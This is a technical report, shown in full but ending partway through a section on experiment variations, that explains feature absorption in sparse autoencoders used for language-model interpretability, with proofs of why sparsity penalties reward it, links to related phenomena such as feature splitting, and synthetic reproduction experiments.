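# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders trained on hierarchical concepts

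## What feature absorption is

Feature absorption is a fault of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), neural networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into separate, readable concepts. An SAE unit may appear to detect a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", but fail to activate on a few words that do start with S. On those words, a more specific unit, such as one that responds only to "short", represents the general concept along with its own. These gaps are hard to notice because the general unit behaves correctly on almost all other words.

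### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, which later layers use as input. This vector can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Much research on how these models work internally starts from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. For example, the further the vector extends along the direction for French text, the more strongly the model would represent the text as French. In this report, a feature is a concept that the model itself represents, whether or not any tool has found it.

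A single neuron, meaning one number in the list, often represents more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The term comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which showed that small networks trained on synthetic data can do this.

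A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so once features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. A readout along one direction then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the earlier literature in calling this effect interference. The overlap is tolerable because features are sparse. Most are absent from any given token, so they rarely interfere with each other.

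It also means that no rotation of the axes will give every feature its own axis. Listing the features separately requires a list longer than the activation vector, with nearly all entries zero for any one token, and an SAE produces such a list.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a longer vector $f$, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{a}$ of the original:

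$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets. Each latent's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ is its encoder direction, which determines which inputs it fires on. Its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The two directions don't have to match, and absorption depends on their being able to differ.

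The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

Training needs no labels. It minimises a loss with two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f),$$

where the first term measures reconstruction error, $S$ grows as the latents become less sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much error is worth accepting for a sparser description. Neither term mentions interpretability. Researchers use sparsity as a stand-in for it, in the expectation that the shortest accurate description of an activation will be the one that names the model's features.

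The L1 penalty is the oldest sparsity method in common use for SAEs. It sets $S$ to the sum of the latent activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty has to use this sum instead of the count of active latents because the count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no signal. It also explains that decoder columns usually have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen every column to compensate, which would lower the penalty without increasing sparsity.

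A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps an average of $k$ latents per input across a batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes each latent that falls below its own learned threshold. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a direct penalty on L0, the average number of latents active on an input. Each of these methods favours a description with fewer active latents over an equally accurate one with more.

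### Parents, children and probes

In language, many features imply a more general one. For example, the token "short" always starts with S, and a comma is always a punctuation mark. The general feature is called the parent and the specific one the child. The child occurs only when the parent does, but the parent often occurs without that child.

Checking whether a latent tracks a concept requires a reference that does not come from the SAE. Researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled model activations, typically by logistic regression. The probe's weights form a vector in activation space, which can serve as the reference direction for the concept. Spelling is a convenient test case because its labels are unambiguous. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained one probe for each letter of the alphabet in *A is for Absorption*, the paper that gave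 absorption its name.

Precision and recall measure how good a detector is. Precision is the share of the tokens it fires on that have the property it detects. Recall is the share of the tokens with that property that it fires on. Suppose 1,000 tokens in a sample start with S, and a latent fires on 800 tokens, 780 of which start with S. Its precision is 97.5% and its recall is 78%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.87.

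The gap between those figures matters because people usually interpret a latent by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly and guessing what they share. This checks precision, but it can't reveal the 220 S-words that the latent missed, because the list only includes inputs that activate it.

### The absorbed solution

Chanin and colleagues explain absorption by describing two ways a pair of latents could represent the word "short" and the feature "starts with S".

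| | Ideal solution | Absorbed solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent 1, encoder (when it fires) | the token starts with S | the token starts with S and is not "short" |
| Latent 1, decoder (what it writes) | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Latent 2, encoder (when it fires) | the token is "short" | the token is "short" |
| Latent 2, decoder (what it writes) | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

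We assume that the directions for "starts with S" and "short", $s$ and $w$, are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation for the token "sun" contains $s$. In both the ideal and the absorbed solutions, only latent 1 fires, and the decoder outputs $s$. The activation for the token "short" contains $s + w$. In the ideal solution, both latents fire, with latent 1 contributing $s$ and latent 2 contributing $w$. In the absorbed solution, only latent 2 fires, and it contributes $s + w$.

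Both solutions produce the same output for each token, so their reconstruction errors are equal. The sparsity term favors the absorbed solution because it activates only one latent on "short", while the ideal solution activates two.

Even an encoder this simple can implement "starts with S, except for this word" by subtraction. If latent 1 has the encoder direction $s - w$, its input is 1 on "sun" and $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short", so it does not fire on "short". A general latent with many absorbed children needs a subtraction for each.

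Absorption affects the encoder of one latent and the decoder of the other. Latent 1's decoder direction is exactly right and matches a probe well, but its encoder misses some inputs that contain the feature. Latent 2's encoder is correct, but its decoder includes an extra direction. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this asymmetry characteristic of absorption, though the 2024 paper had cautioned that an encoder and decoder may also differ for other reasons.

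With absorption, the "starts with S" direction still reaches the later layers through latent 2, but one latent no longer corresponds to one concept. Someone who looks only at latent 1 would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent "short" as an S-word. Chanin and colleagues found a "starts with S" latent with this gap in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

Absorption does not depend on spelling. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of increasing width on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words in general, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding general latent did not fire on "Lily", and a latent dedicated to that name fired instead.

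Absorption can also be partial. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up post from October 2024, used the term for a result on synthetic data in which the strengths of parent and child varied relative to each other. The parent's latent sometimes fired weakly on the child's inputs and sometimes did not fire at all. This makes absorption harder to measure, because a test that looks only for latents that don't fire will miss those that fire weakly.

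### Splitting and other relatives

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, an older and often milder phenomenon in which a concept covered by one latent in a narrow dictionary can be shared among several more specific latents in a wider one. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. They found one base64 latent in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. They were puzzled at first that one of the three did not respond to some base64 strings, but then found that each responded to a different kind of base64 text. One responded more to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text.

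Chanin and colleagues give a spelling example from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. One of these SAEs, trained on the first layer of a Gemma 2 model, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Two of its latents align with the probe for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", such as the "li" in the name "Søli", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with an uppercase "L".

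To confirm that the pair belongs together, they used a $k$-sparse probe, a linear classifier restricted to the $k$ most useful latents. The probe's F1 score rises clearly for the letter L when $k$ increases from one to two, but barely changes for N, which suggests that N has a single main latent.

The two "L" latents are easy to describe and together cover the concept, so a user who knows about both loses little. The cases that the "starts with S" latent misses are instead spread across latents for individual words, and a user can't tell from its description which words those are.

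Chanin and colleagues say that splitting need not be a problem, and that whether one "L" latent or two is more useful depends on the purpose. Bussmann and colleagues are more concerned. When a punctuation latent splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, although the language model may well use that concept. The punctuation direction is present only as a component of each specific latent's decoder. On this view, absorption is partial splitting, in which the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. Both views seem fair, and which matters more depends on whether somebody wanted to monitor the missing general concept.

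Absorption differs from two other distortions, feature composition and feature hedging. In feature composition, an SAE merges independent concepts that happen to occur together into one latent. For example, "red" and "triangle" become "red triangle", although there is no hierarchy between them. Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents to give each of two correlated features its own. The SAE then mixes part of one feature into the latent for the other because this lowers the reconstruction error.

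The meaning of "absorption" is not quite settled. In the more usual sense, that of Chanin and colleagues, the child concepts keep their own latents, but the parent's latent stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word when a parent and its children, such as "fruit" with "apple" and "banana", collapse into one shared direction and the children lose their separate latents.

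### Where the idea came from

When Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in October 2023, they conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that a narrower dictionary gives a coarser summary of the same set. On this view, widening a dictionary brings its features closer to the true ones.

Demian Till disputed this in a February 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* Till considers a model with three features and an SAE with three latents. Two of the features are common and often present together, and the third is rare. Ideally, each feature would have its own latent. But the L1 penalty may favour one latent for the first feature alone, one for the second alone, and one for the two together, because the SAE can then represent the frequent combination with one active latent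 instead of two. This leaves no latent for the rare feature, but if that feature is rare enough, the extra reconstruction error is smaller than the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

Till also noted that the encoder would need inhibitory weights to switch off the single-feature latents whenever both features are present. This switching off is the hole in latent 1 above, which Till described seven months before it was named. In Till's example, the features are not hierarchical. Either common feature can occur alone, so the combination needs its own latent. When one feature implies the other, the child never occurs without the parent, so the child's latent can represent the combination and no extra latent is needed.

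In the post, Till interprets splitting differently from Bricken and colleagues. They had found that a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose split into several latents for "the" in particular branches of mathematics as the dictionary grew. Till suggested that the model might have only a feature for "the" and features for the topics, and that the wider dictionary might use its spare capacity to store more combinations of them.

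Commenters added some quick evidence. One had a toy SAE whose latents were all mixtures of true features. Another reported that the decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small were much less perpendicular than random directions. The second finding fits Till's account, but it would also fit a model whose true features cluster, as Bricken and colleagues supposed.

Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption in September 2024, in work from LASR Labs, a research programme. They gave a specific condition for it (one feature implies another) and examples in SAEs that other researchers were already using, both of which the forum argument had lacked. Their paper, *A is for Absorption*, was an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

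Doubts about "true features" have grown since then. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Makelov and colleagues in which the data contain only two features, yet a dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary of two across a wide range of penalty weights. A wider dictionary can therefore split a concept even when the data have no finer structure. Splitting alone is poor evidence for finer features, although this result does not show whether any particular split in a language model is an artefact.

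Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether latents can be broken down further. They trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. With about four active units per direction, it explained 55% of the variance in those directions. An earlier experiment of the same kind, which Chanin and colleagues cite, decomposed an "Einstein" latent into components including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". One would expect the last component if the "Einstein" latent had absorbed the first-letter feature.

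## Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

The ideal and absorbed solutions for "short" reconstruct equally well, but the absorbed one uses fewer latents and so has a lower loss. Because gradient descent moves in small steps, this lower loss would matter little if the loss rose on the way from the ideal solution to the absorbed one. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues connect the two solutions by a continuous path and prove that the loss falls along all of it.

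### The proof

In the proof, a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of length 1. The activation vector $h$ is the sum of the directions of the features present. Since the child never occurs without the parent, $h$ is $f_1$ (with probability $p_{10}$), $f_1 + f_2$ (probability $p_{11}$) or zero (probability $p_{00}$). Two latents, with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, represent these features. The proof leaves out bias terms and assumes that other latents represent everything else perfectly.

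A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

$$\text{encoders: } f_1 - \delta f_2,\;\; f_2 \qquad\qquad \text{decoders: } f_1,\;\; f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the ideal solution, and $\delta = 1$ gives the absorbed one. Each possible input can be checked in turn:

| Input | Probability | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $f_1$ | $p_{10}$ | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
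| $f_1 + f_2$ | $p_{11}$ | $1 - \delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$ |
| 0 | $p_{00}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle row depends on $\delta$. In that row, the general latent's input is $(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta$, so its output is $\delta f_1$ short of the parent's direction. The child's latent adds the missing $\delta f_1$, so reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1.

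The L1 cost is the average of $z_1 + z_2$. An input with only the parent costs 1, and an input with both features costs $(1 - \delta) + 1$, which gives

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

The derivative with respect to $\delta$ is $-p_{11}$, so the penalty falls at a constant rate as absorption increases. Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, as in Chanin and colleagues' main synthetic experiment. Then $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, and full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The general latent then fires on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, so its recall drops to 80%.

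The path ends at $\delta = 1$ because the general latent's activation is then zero and can't go lower. Increasing $\delta$ further would make the child's latent write too much of the parent's direction, which adds reconstruction error without reducing the sparsity penalty.

The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, hardly matters here. Reconstruction error is zero all along the path, so only the penalty term changes the loss, and any positive $\lambda$ favours full absorption. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the slope of the loss gentler but doesn't reverse it.

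### Relaxing the assumptions

Chanin and colleagues note that their conclusion assumes an SAE whose weights take these particular forms. The proof also assumes idealised data. Only some of these assumptions affect the conclusion.

One concerns the length of the decoder columns. The child's decoder has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the absorbing latent writes a longer vector at no extra charge. L1 SAEs usually forbid this by fixing every column at length 1. The child's latent must then fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to write the same vector, and an input with both features costs

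$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. With the same frequencies, the absorbed solution costs about 0.271 instead of 0.25. The saving shrinks from 0.05 to 0.029, so roughly two fifths of the original saving came from the free length. The cost still falls at every step, though more slowly as $\delta$ approaches 1. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove the corresponding result for features of varying strength.

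Some SAEs leave the column lengths free and multiply each activation by its column's length in the penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this has the same optimal solutions as fixing the lengths, up to rescaling. It therefore doesn't prevent absorption either.

Fixed lengths also allow a stronger conclusion that doesn't depend on the $\delta$ family. A sum of unit vectors with positive weights can't be longer than the sum of the weights. Any exact reconstruction of $f_1 + f_2$ therefore has an L1 penalty of at least $\sqrt{2}$, and any exact reconstruction of $f_1$ has a penalty of at least 1. Full absorption achieves both minimums, so no dictionary of any width can reconstruct these inputs exactly with a lower L1 penalty.

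According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), a 2026 research agenda by Lionel Levine contains a related proof for the case where an ideal procedure, rather than an encoder, picks the activations. The best two-column dictionary again has one column along the parent and one along the normalised sum of parent and child.

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty even when the features aren't perpendicular. If the cosine between them is $c$, their sum has length $\sqrt{2 + 2c}$, which is below 2 unless the two directions are identical. The incentive for absorption weakens as the directions become more similar.

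Variation in the parent's strength matters more. Suppose the parent has strength $a$ when the child is present with strength 1. The child's latent supplies $\delta$ of the parent, and the general latent fires at $a - \delta$ to supply the rest. Reconstruction is perfect only while $a$ is at least $\delta$. Below that, the child's latent adds too much of the parent, and no latent can subtract the excess. A good compromise, called partial absorption, sets $\delta$ near the low end of the parent's usual range, so the general latent still fires weakly.

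One of Chanin and colleagues' trained SAEs fits this description closely. Its general latent fired at 0.22, 0.12 and 0 when the parent's strength $a$ was 1.0, 0.9 and 0.75, which matches $a - 0.78$ with negative values set to zero. The child's latent fired at about 1.27, which matches $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2}$.

The result depends most on the assumption that the child never appears without the parent. Real hierarchies often violate this assumption, so the calculation below drops it. This extension is not in Chanin and colleagues' work, and it is valid only within their $\delta$ family, with column lengths left free.

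Let the child appear alone with probability $p_{01}$. On the input $f_2$, the general latent stays off and the child's latent writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The squared error is $\delta^2$, because the reconstruction contains some of a parent that isn't there. The total loss is

$$p_{01}\,\delta^2 + \lambda\left[p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10} + p_{01}\right],$$

and it is lowest at

$$\delta^* = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\lambda\,p_{11}}{2\,p_{01}}\right).$$

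Suppose the child is still present on 5% of inputs, but only 95% of those contain the parent. Then $p_{11} = 0.0475$, $p_{01} = 0.0025$ and $\delta^* = \min(1, 9.5\lambda)$. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ gives $\delta^* \approx 0.1$, a penalty of 0.05 gives about 0.48, and full absorption requires a $\lambda$ of at least 0.105. With unit-length columns, the threshold for full absorption rises to about 0.41.

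A leaky hierarchy makes absorption partial but does not prevent it. The reconstruction error grows with the square of $\delta$, while the reduction in the sparsity penalty grows in proportion to $\delta$, so a small enough positive $\delta$ always lowers the total loss. The strength of the penalty, which did not matter in the original proof, now determines how much absorption occurs.

The formula does not reliably predict the size of the effect in a trained SAE. Chanin and colleagues trained one on data with this 95-to-5 split, and its general latent fell to 0.67 when both features were present, so $\delta$ was about 0.33. With the L1 coefficient they list for their synthetic experiments, $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the formula gives about 0.0003. The reason for the gap is unclear. Their code may scale the two parts of the loss differently from the written formula, or training may have stopped well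 short of the minimum.

### Why parent and child latents cannot coexist at an optimum

Dorrell's analysis covers dictionaries with thousands of latents, rather than two features in isolation, for the L1 loss with unit-length columns. It makes no assumption about how the data arose, and examines what must be true of any dictionary that small changes can't improve.

For a pair of latents, A and B, define B's relative deviation as its activation minus its mean, divided by its mean. This is $-1$ whenever B is off and positive whenever B fires above its average. At an optimum, minus the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of B's relative deviation over the inputs where A is off.

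Let A be a "dog" latent and B a "labrador" latent, neither with any absorption. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range is the single value $-1$. However rare labradors are, the pair is stable only if the cosine is 1, which means that both latents write the same direction. Otherwise, the loss can be improved by the change used in Chanin and colleagues' proof, which moves some of the "dog" latent's activation to the "labrador" latent. This doesn't make any activation negative, because "labrador" fires only when "dog" does.

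Absorption removes the instability. In the numerical example, the child's latent is active on some inputs where the general latent is off. Its rescaled activation then ranges from $-1$ to 19, and the negative of the cosine, about $-0.71$, lies inside that range.

Splitting "dog" into one latent per breed works for the same reason, since only one of those latents fires at a time. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". Bussmann and colleagues similarly describe absorption as partial splitting.

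Dorrell applied the test to an L1 SAE for GPT-2 small. On text like its training data, none of 14 million pairs of latents failed. Some pairs did fail on French or German Wikipedia and on code, and these failures tended to be hierarchical. In French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords fired so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

The clean result is weaker evidence than you would expect from the figure of 14 million, because the test is easy to pass. A sparse latent has a very low mean activation, so when the two latents' directions are perpendicular, one ordinary firing while the other latent is off is enough to pass. The test can still catch something, as the failures on unfamiliar text show.

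The conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. They rule out an intact parent–child pair but don't determine whether absorption or full splitting will replace it. They also assume ideal activations, which a one-layer encoder may not be able to produce.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer another formal account in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as a set of data points and ask how well it matches the set that a latent or group of latents picks out. This lets them describe splitting, absorption and hierarchy in the same terms.

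### Summing activations and counting latents

As $\delta$ increases from 0 to 1, the general latent's activation weakens steadily but reaches zero only at $\delta = 1$, so L1 and L0 reward absorption at different points. The penalties below use the earlier frequencies and assume that the child never occurs without its parent.

| $\delta$ | L1, free column length | L1, unit-length columns | Average number of active latents (L0) |
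| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.263 | 0.275 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

An SAE trained with an L1 penalty can develop absorption gradually, because each small change toward it lowers the loss. An L0 penalty counts only how many latents are active, so it is the same for a half-absorbed solution as for the ideal one and falls only when the general latent's activation reaches zero.

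Jin and colleagues state that L1 and TopK both strictly favour absorption. Their proof for L1 covers every intermediate degree of absorption. For TopK, they compare only no absorption with full absorption, which reduces the number of active latents from two to one.

If the child sometimes appears alone, the best solution in the $\delta$ family under an L0 penalty has either no absorption or full absorption. Intermediate values of $\delta$ add error without reducing the penalty. Full absorption adds an error of $p_{01}$ and reduces the penalty by $\lambda p_{11}$, so with the 95-to-5 split it lowers the total loss when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.053. Below that threshold, the best L0 solution has no absorption, whereas the best L1 solution always has a little.

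A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption can still lower its reconstruction error on other features. When absorption switches off a latent, another latent can take its place among the $k$ active ones and represent something else. If $k$ is already large enough for every feature present, the free slot doesn't reduce the error, and this incentive disappears.

In Chanin and colleagues' BatchTopK experiment, the SAE could use only two latents per input on average. The synthetic data had ten independent features, each present on 15% of inputs, a parent present on 40%, and a child present on 60% of the inputs that contained the parent. The average input therefore contained $1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14$ features, so the ideal solution would exceed the limit. Full absorption saves one latent on the 24% of inputs that contain the child, which lowers the average to 1.90, just within the limit.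 The trained SAE did absorb the parent.

TopK training could plausibly get past the flat stretch in the L0 column and reach the drop at the end, though the mechanism described here is inferred from how TopK works and these papers don't test it. When the budget is tight, TopK sometimes discards the general latent on an input that contains both features, because other latents fired more strongly. The reconstruction then lacks the parent's direction, and the gradient adds some of that direction to the decoders of the latents still active, including the child's. On other inputs, where TopK keeps the general latent, the parent's direction is now too strong, so the gradient lowers the general latent's response to the child. This makes TopK more likely to discard the general latent the next time.

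A JumpReLU threshold shortens the flat stretch in a similar way. The general latent turns off once $1 - \delta$ falls below its threshold, before $\delta$ reaches 1, which causes a small reconstruction error.

### Why wider dictionaries offer more opportunities

Absorption can stop a general latent, such as "starts with S", from firing on "short" only if the dictionary also has a latent for "short". In a narrow dictionary, most words have no latent of their own. The "starts with S" latent then fires on all such words that start with S, and the details specific to each word become reconstruction error. Widening the dictionary adds latents for individual words, each of which could absorb the general feature.

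Absorption also reduces the sparsity penalty for adding those latents. Before "short" has its own latent, its token has an L1 penalty of 1, from the general latent alone. A separate latent for the word raises this to 2, but an absorbing latent raises it only to 1.41. Under L0, a separate latent raises the count from one to two, while an absorbing latent leaves it at one. A TopK SAE can therefore represent an extra word without using any more of its k active latents.

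Each absorbed word further lowers the general latent's recall. If a wider dictionary also absorbs a second word, present on 3% of inputs, the general latent fires on 17% of inputs instead of 20%, and its recall falls from 80% to 68%. Chanin and colleagues did find higher absorption rates in wider SAEs for Gemma 2.

This adding up depends on the children excluding each other, as words do, since a token can't be both "short" and "snake". Suppose two children can appear together, and each one's latent has absorbed a share $\delta$ of the parent. When both appear, their latents together write $2\delta f_1$. The general latent can compensate only while $\delta$ is at most one half. Beyond that, the parent's direction is too strong in the reconstruction. Full absorption should therefore be less likely in hierarchies whose children often co-occur than in spelling. In HiPACE, Zhang and colleagues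 derive a threshold for inputs with several active children, but for the other sense of absorption, in which the children lose their own latents.

Dorrell's analysis also explains why widening the dictionary has no natural stopping point under L1. If an input activates two latents with different decoder directions, a new latent in the direction of their combined output could produce the same vector with less total activation. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary has one for each distinct direction from the decoder's constant offset to the data, except that inputs very close to the offset need no latent.

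In the two-feature example, the data lie along $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, which are the decoder directions of the fully absorbed solution. Even an unlimited dictionary would not return $f_2$ on its own, because the child never occurs without the parent. This counts against Bricken and colleagues' early conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return a model's true features, at least for dictionaries trained with L1.

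### Why absorbed solutions can persist

Training does not always end in a solution with a low loss. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study where it might get stuck. Their theory covers SAEs and some related networks, and relies on a property called piecewise biconvexity.

A function is convex if it is bowl-shaped, so that any point where it is flat is a minimum. An SAE's reconstruction error is not convex in all its weights at once, but it is convex in the decoder weights if the encoder is held fixed. If the decoder is held fixed, the error is convex in the encoder weights only within a piece, meaning a region of weights where no latent starts or stops responding to a feature. Tang and colleagues call a point a partial minimum if neither changing the decoder alone nor changing the encoder alone within the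 same piece can improve it.

The theorem on partial minima applies to assignments of features to latents in which each feature activates exactly one latent. If an encoder can produce such an assignment, and at least one latent is assigned two or more features, then a partial minimum exists with that assignment and nonzero reconstruction error.

The theorem on absorption concerns parents that consist of several sub-concepts. If an encoder can give each parent one latent that responds to all of its sub-concepts, then for every parent there is at least one sub-concept that an encoder can move to its own latent, leaving the general latent to respond to the rest.

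In the paper's example, a "Dog" latent should respond to Border Collies, Golden Retrievers, Huskies and German Shepherds, but the breeds will generally activate it by different amounts. The proof weakens the latent's response relative to its firing threshold until the breed that activates it least no longer does, then adds a latent aligned with that breed. If that breed is the Border Collie, the result is a Border Collie latent and a "Dog" latent that misses Border Collies. Since the "Dog" latent still covers three breeds, the earlier theorem implies that a partial minimum with this arrangement exists.

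This helps to explain why a hole in a general latent can survive long training. Once the weights settle at such a point, changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. Changing both together might still lower it, and the paper does not prove that gradient descent ends up at these points.

The loss that Tang and colleagues analyse contains only reconstruction error, so it omits the sparsity saving from $p_{11}(2-\delta)$. Their theory also gives no reason to expect the hole, because by the same theorem the intact "Dog" latent, which covers four breeds, has a partial minimum too. Any advantage for the Border Collie latent here would come from reconstruction, because three breeds fit one decoder direction at least as well as four.

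Tang and colleagues' results also depend on inputs rarely containing more than one feature. They replace the true loss with the sum of the errors on each feature when it appears alone. With $n$ features, each present with probability at most $q$, they show that this changes the loss by at most $n^2 q^2 C$, where $C$ is the largest possible squared error. They require $q \le 1/n$, which means at most one feature per input on average. At $q = 1/n$ the bound equals $C$ and is uninformative, so the approximation is useful only for much sparser data. Their own synthetic benchmark has 1,000 features, each present 1% of the time, or about ten per input.

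This assumption is awkward for absorption, because a child that always comes with its parent never appears alone and so would have no weight in the simplified loss. Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining "Dog" as the union of its breeds, without a direction of its own. Their theorem can therefore describe a general latent that fails to fire on some breeds, but not the transfer of the parent's direction into the child's decoder.

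It is still uncertain how well these results describe large trained SAEs. Plascencia trained L1 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, varying the share of features in parent–child pairs. None of the 200 training runs, nor any of 3,300 further runs with a more common optimiser, produced a latent that merged two features as the two-feature optimum does. But none of the runs recovered the full set of features either, even when no features were nested. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but most latents stayed far from any true feature. An SAE cannot absorb a parent feature it has not learned, so these runs are not evidence against the incentive to absorb. They do show that training can find a dictionary very different from the one with the lowest loss.

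## Reproducing absorption on synthetic data

Nobody has a list of the features inside a language model, so when a latent for a concept fails to fire on a word, it is unclear whether the SAE absorbed the concept or the model does not represent it for that word. Synthetic data removes this ambiguity because the experimenter chooses the features and knows when each one is present. Chanin and colleagues produced absorption this way with only four features and four latents.

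### The four-feature experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose four perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, one for each feature.
2. For each sample, turn on feature 0 with probability 0.25 and features 1, 2 and 3 with probability 0.05 each. The sample is the sum of the directions of the features that are on.
3. Train an SAE with four latents on 100 million samples, with an L1 coefficient of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Chanin and colleagues used SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs.
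4. Compute the cosine between each true feature and each latent's encoder and decoder directions.

In the first run, the features are independent, and the SAE recovers all of them. Each latent's encoder and decoder line up with a single feature. This control shows that the SAE has enough latents and training to recover the features.

In the second run, feature 1 occurs only when feature 0 is on, with probability 0.2, and nothing else changes. Feature 1 is therefore still present on 5% of samples. The SAE still recovers features 2 and 3, but it learns the absorbed solution for features 0 and 1. The latent for feature 0 doesn't fire when feature 1 is present, and the latent for feature 1 outputs both features' directions. Since feature 1 is as common as before, its rarity can't be the cause of the absorption.

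The table shows how strongly the two latents fire on sample inputs in this run and in two variations.

| Experiment | Parent's strength | Child's strength | General latent | Child's latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict hierarchy | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
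| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes occurs alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

The 1.42 in the second row is close to $\sqrt{2}$, the value calculated earlier for full absorption with unit-length columns.

### Changing one assumption at a time

In the first variation, the parent's strength varies around 1 with a variance of 0.1. This produces the partial absorption explained earlier, in which the child's latent adds a fixed amount of the parent's direction and the general latent fires weakly to make up any shortfall.

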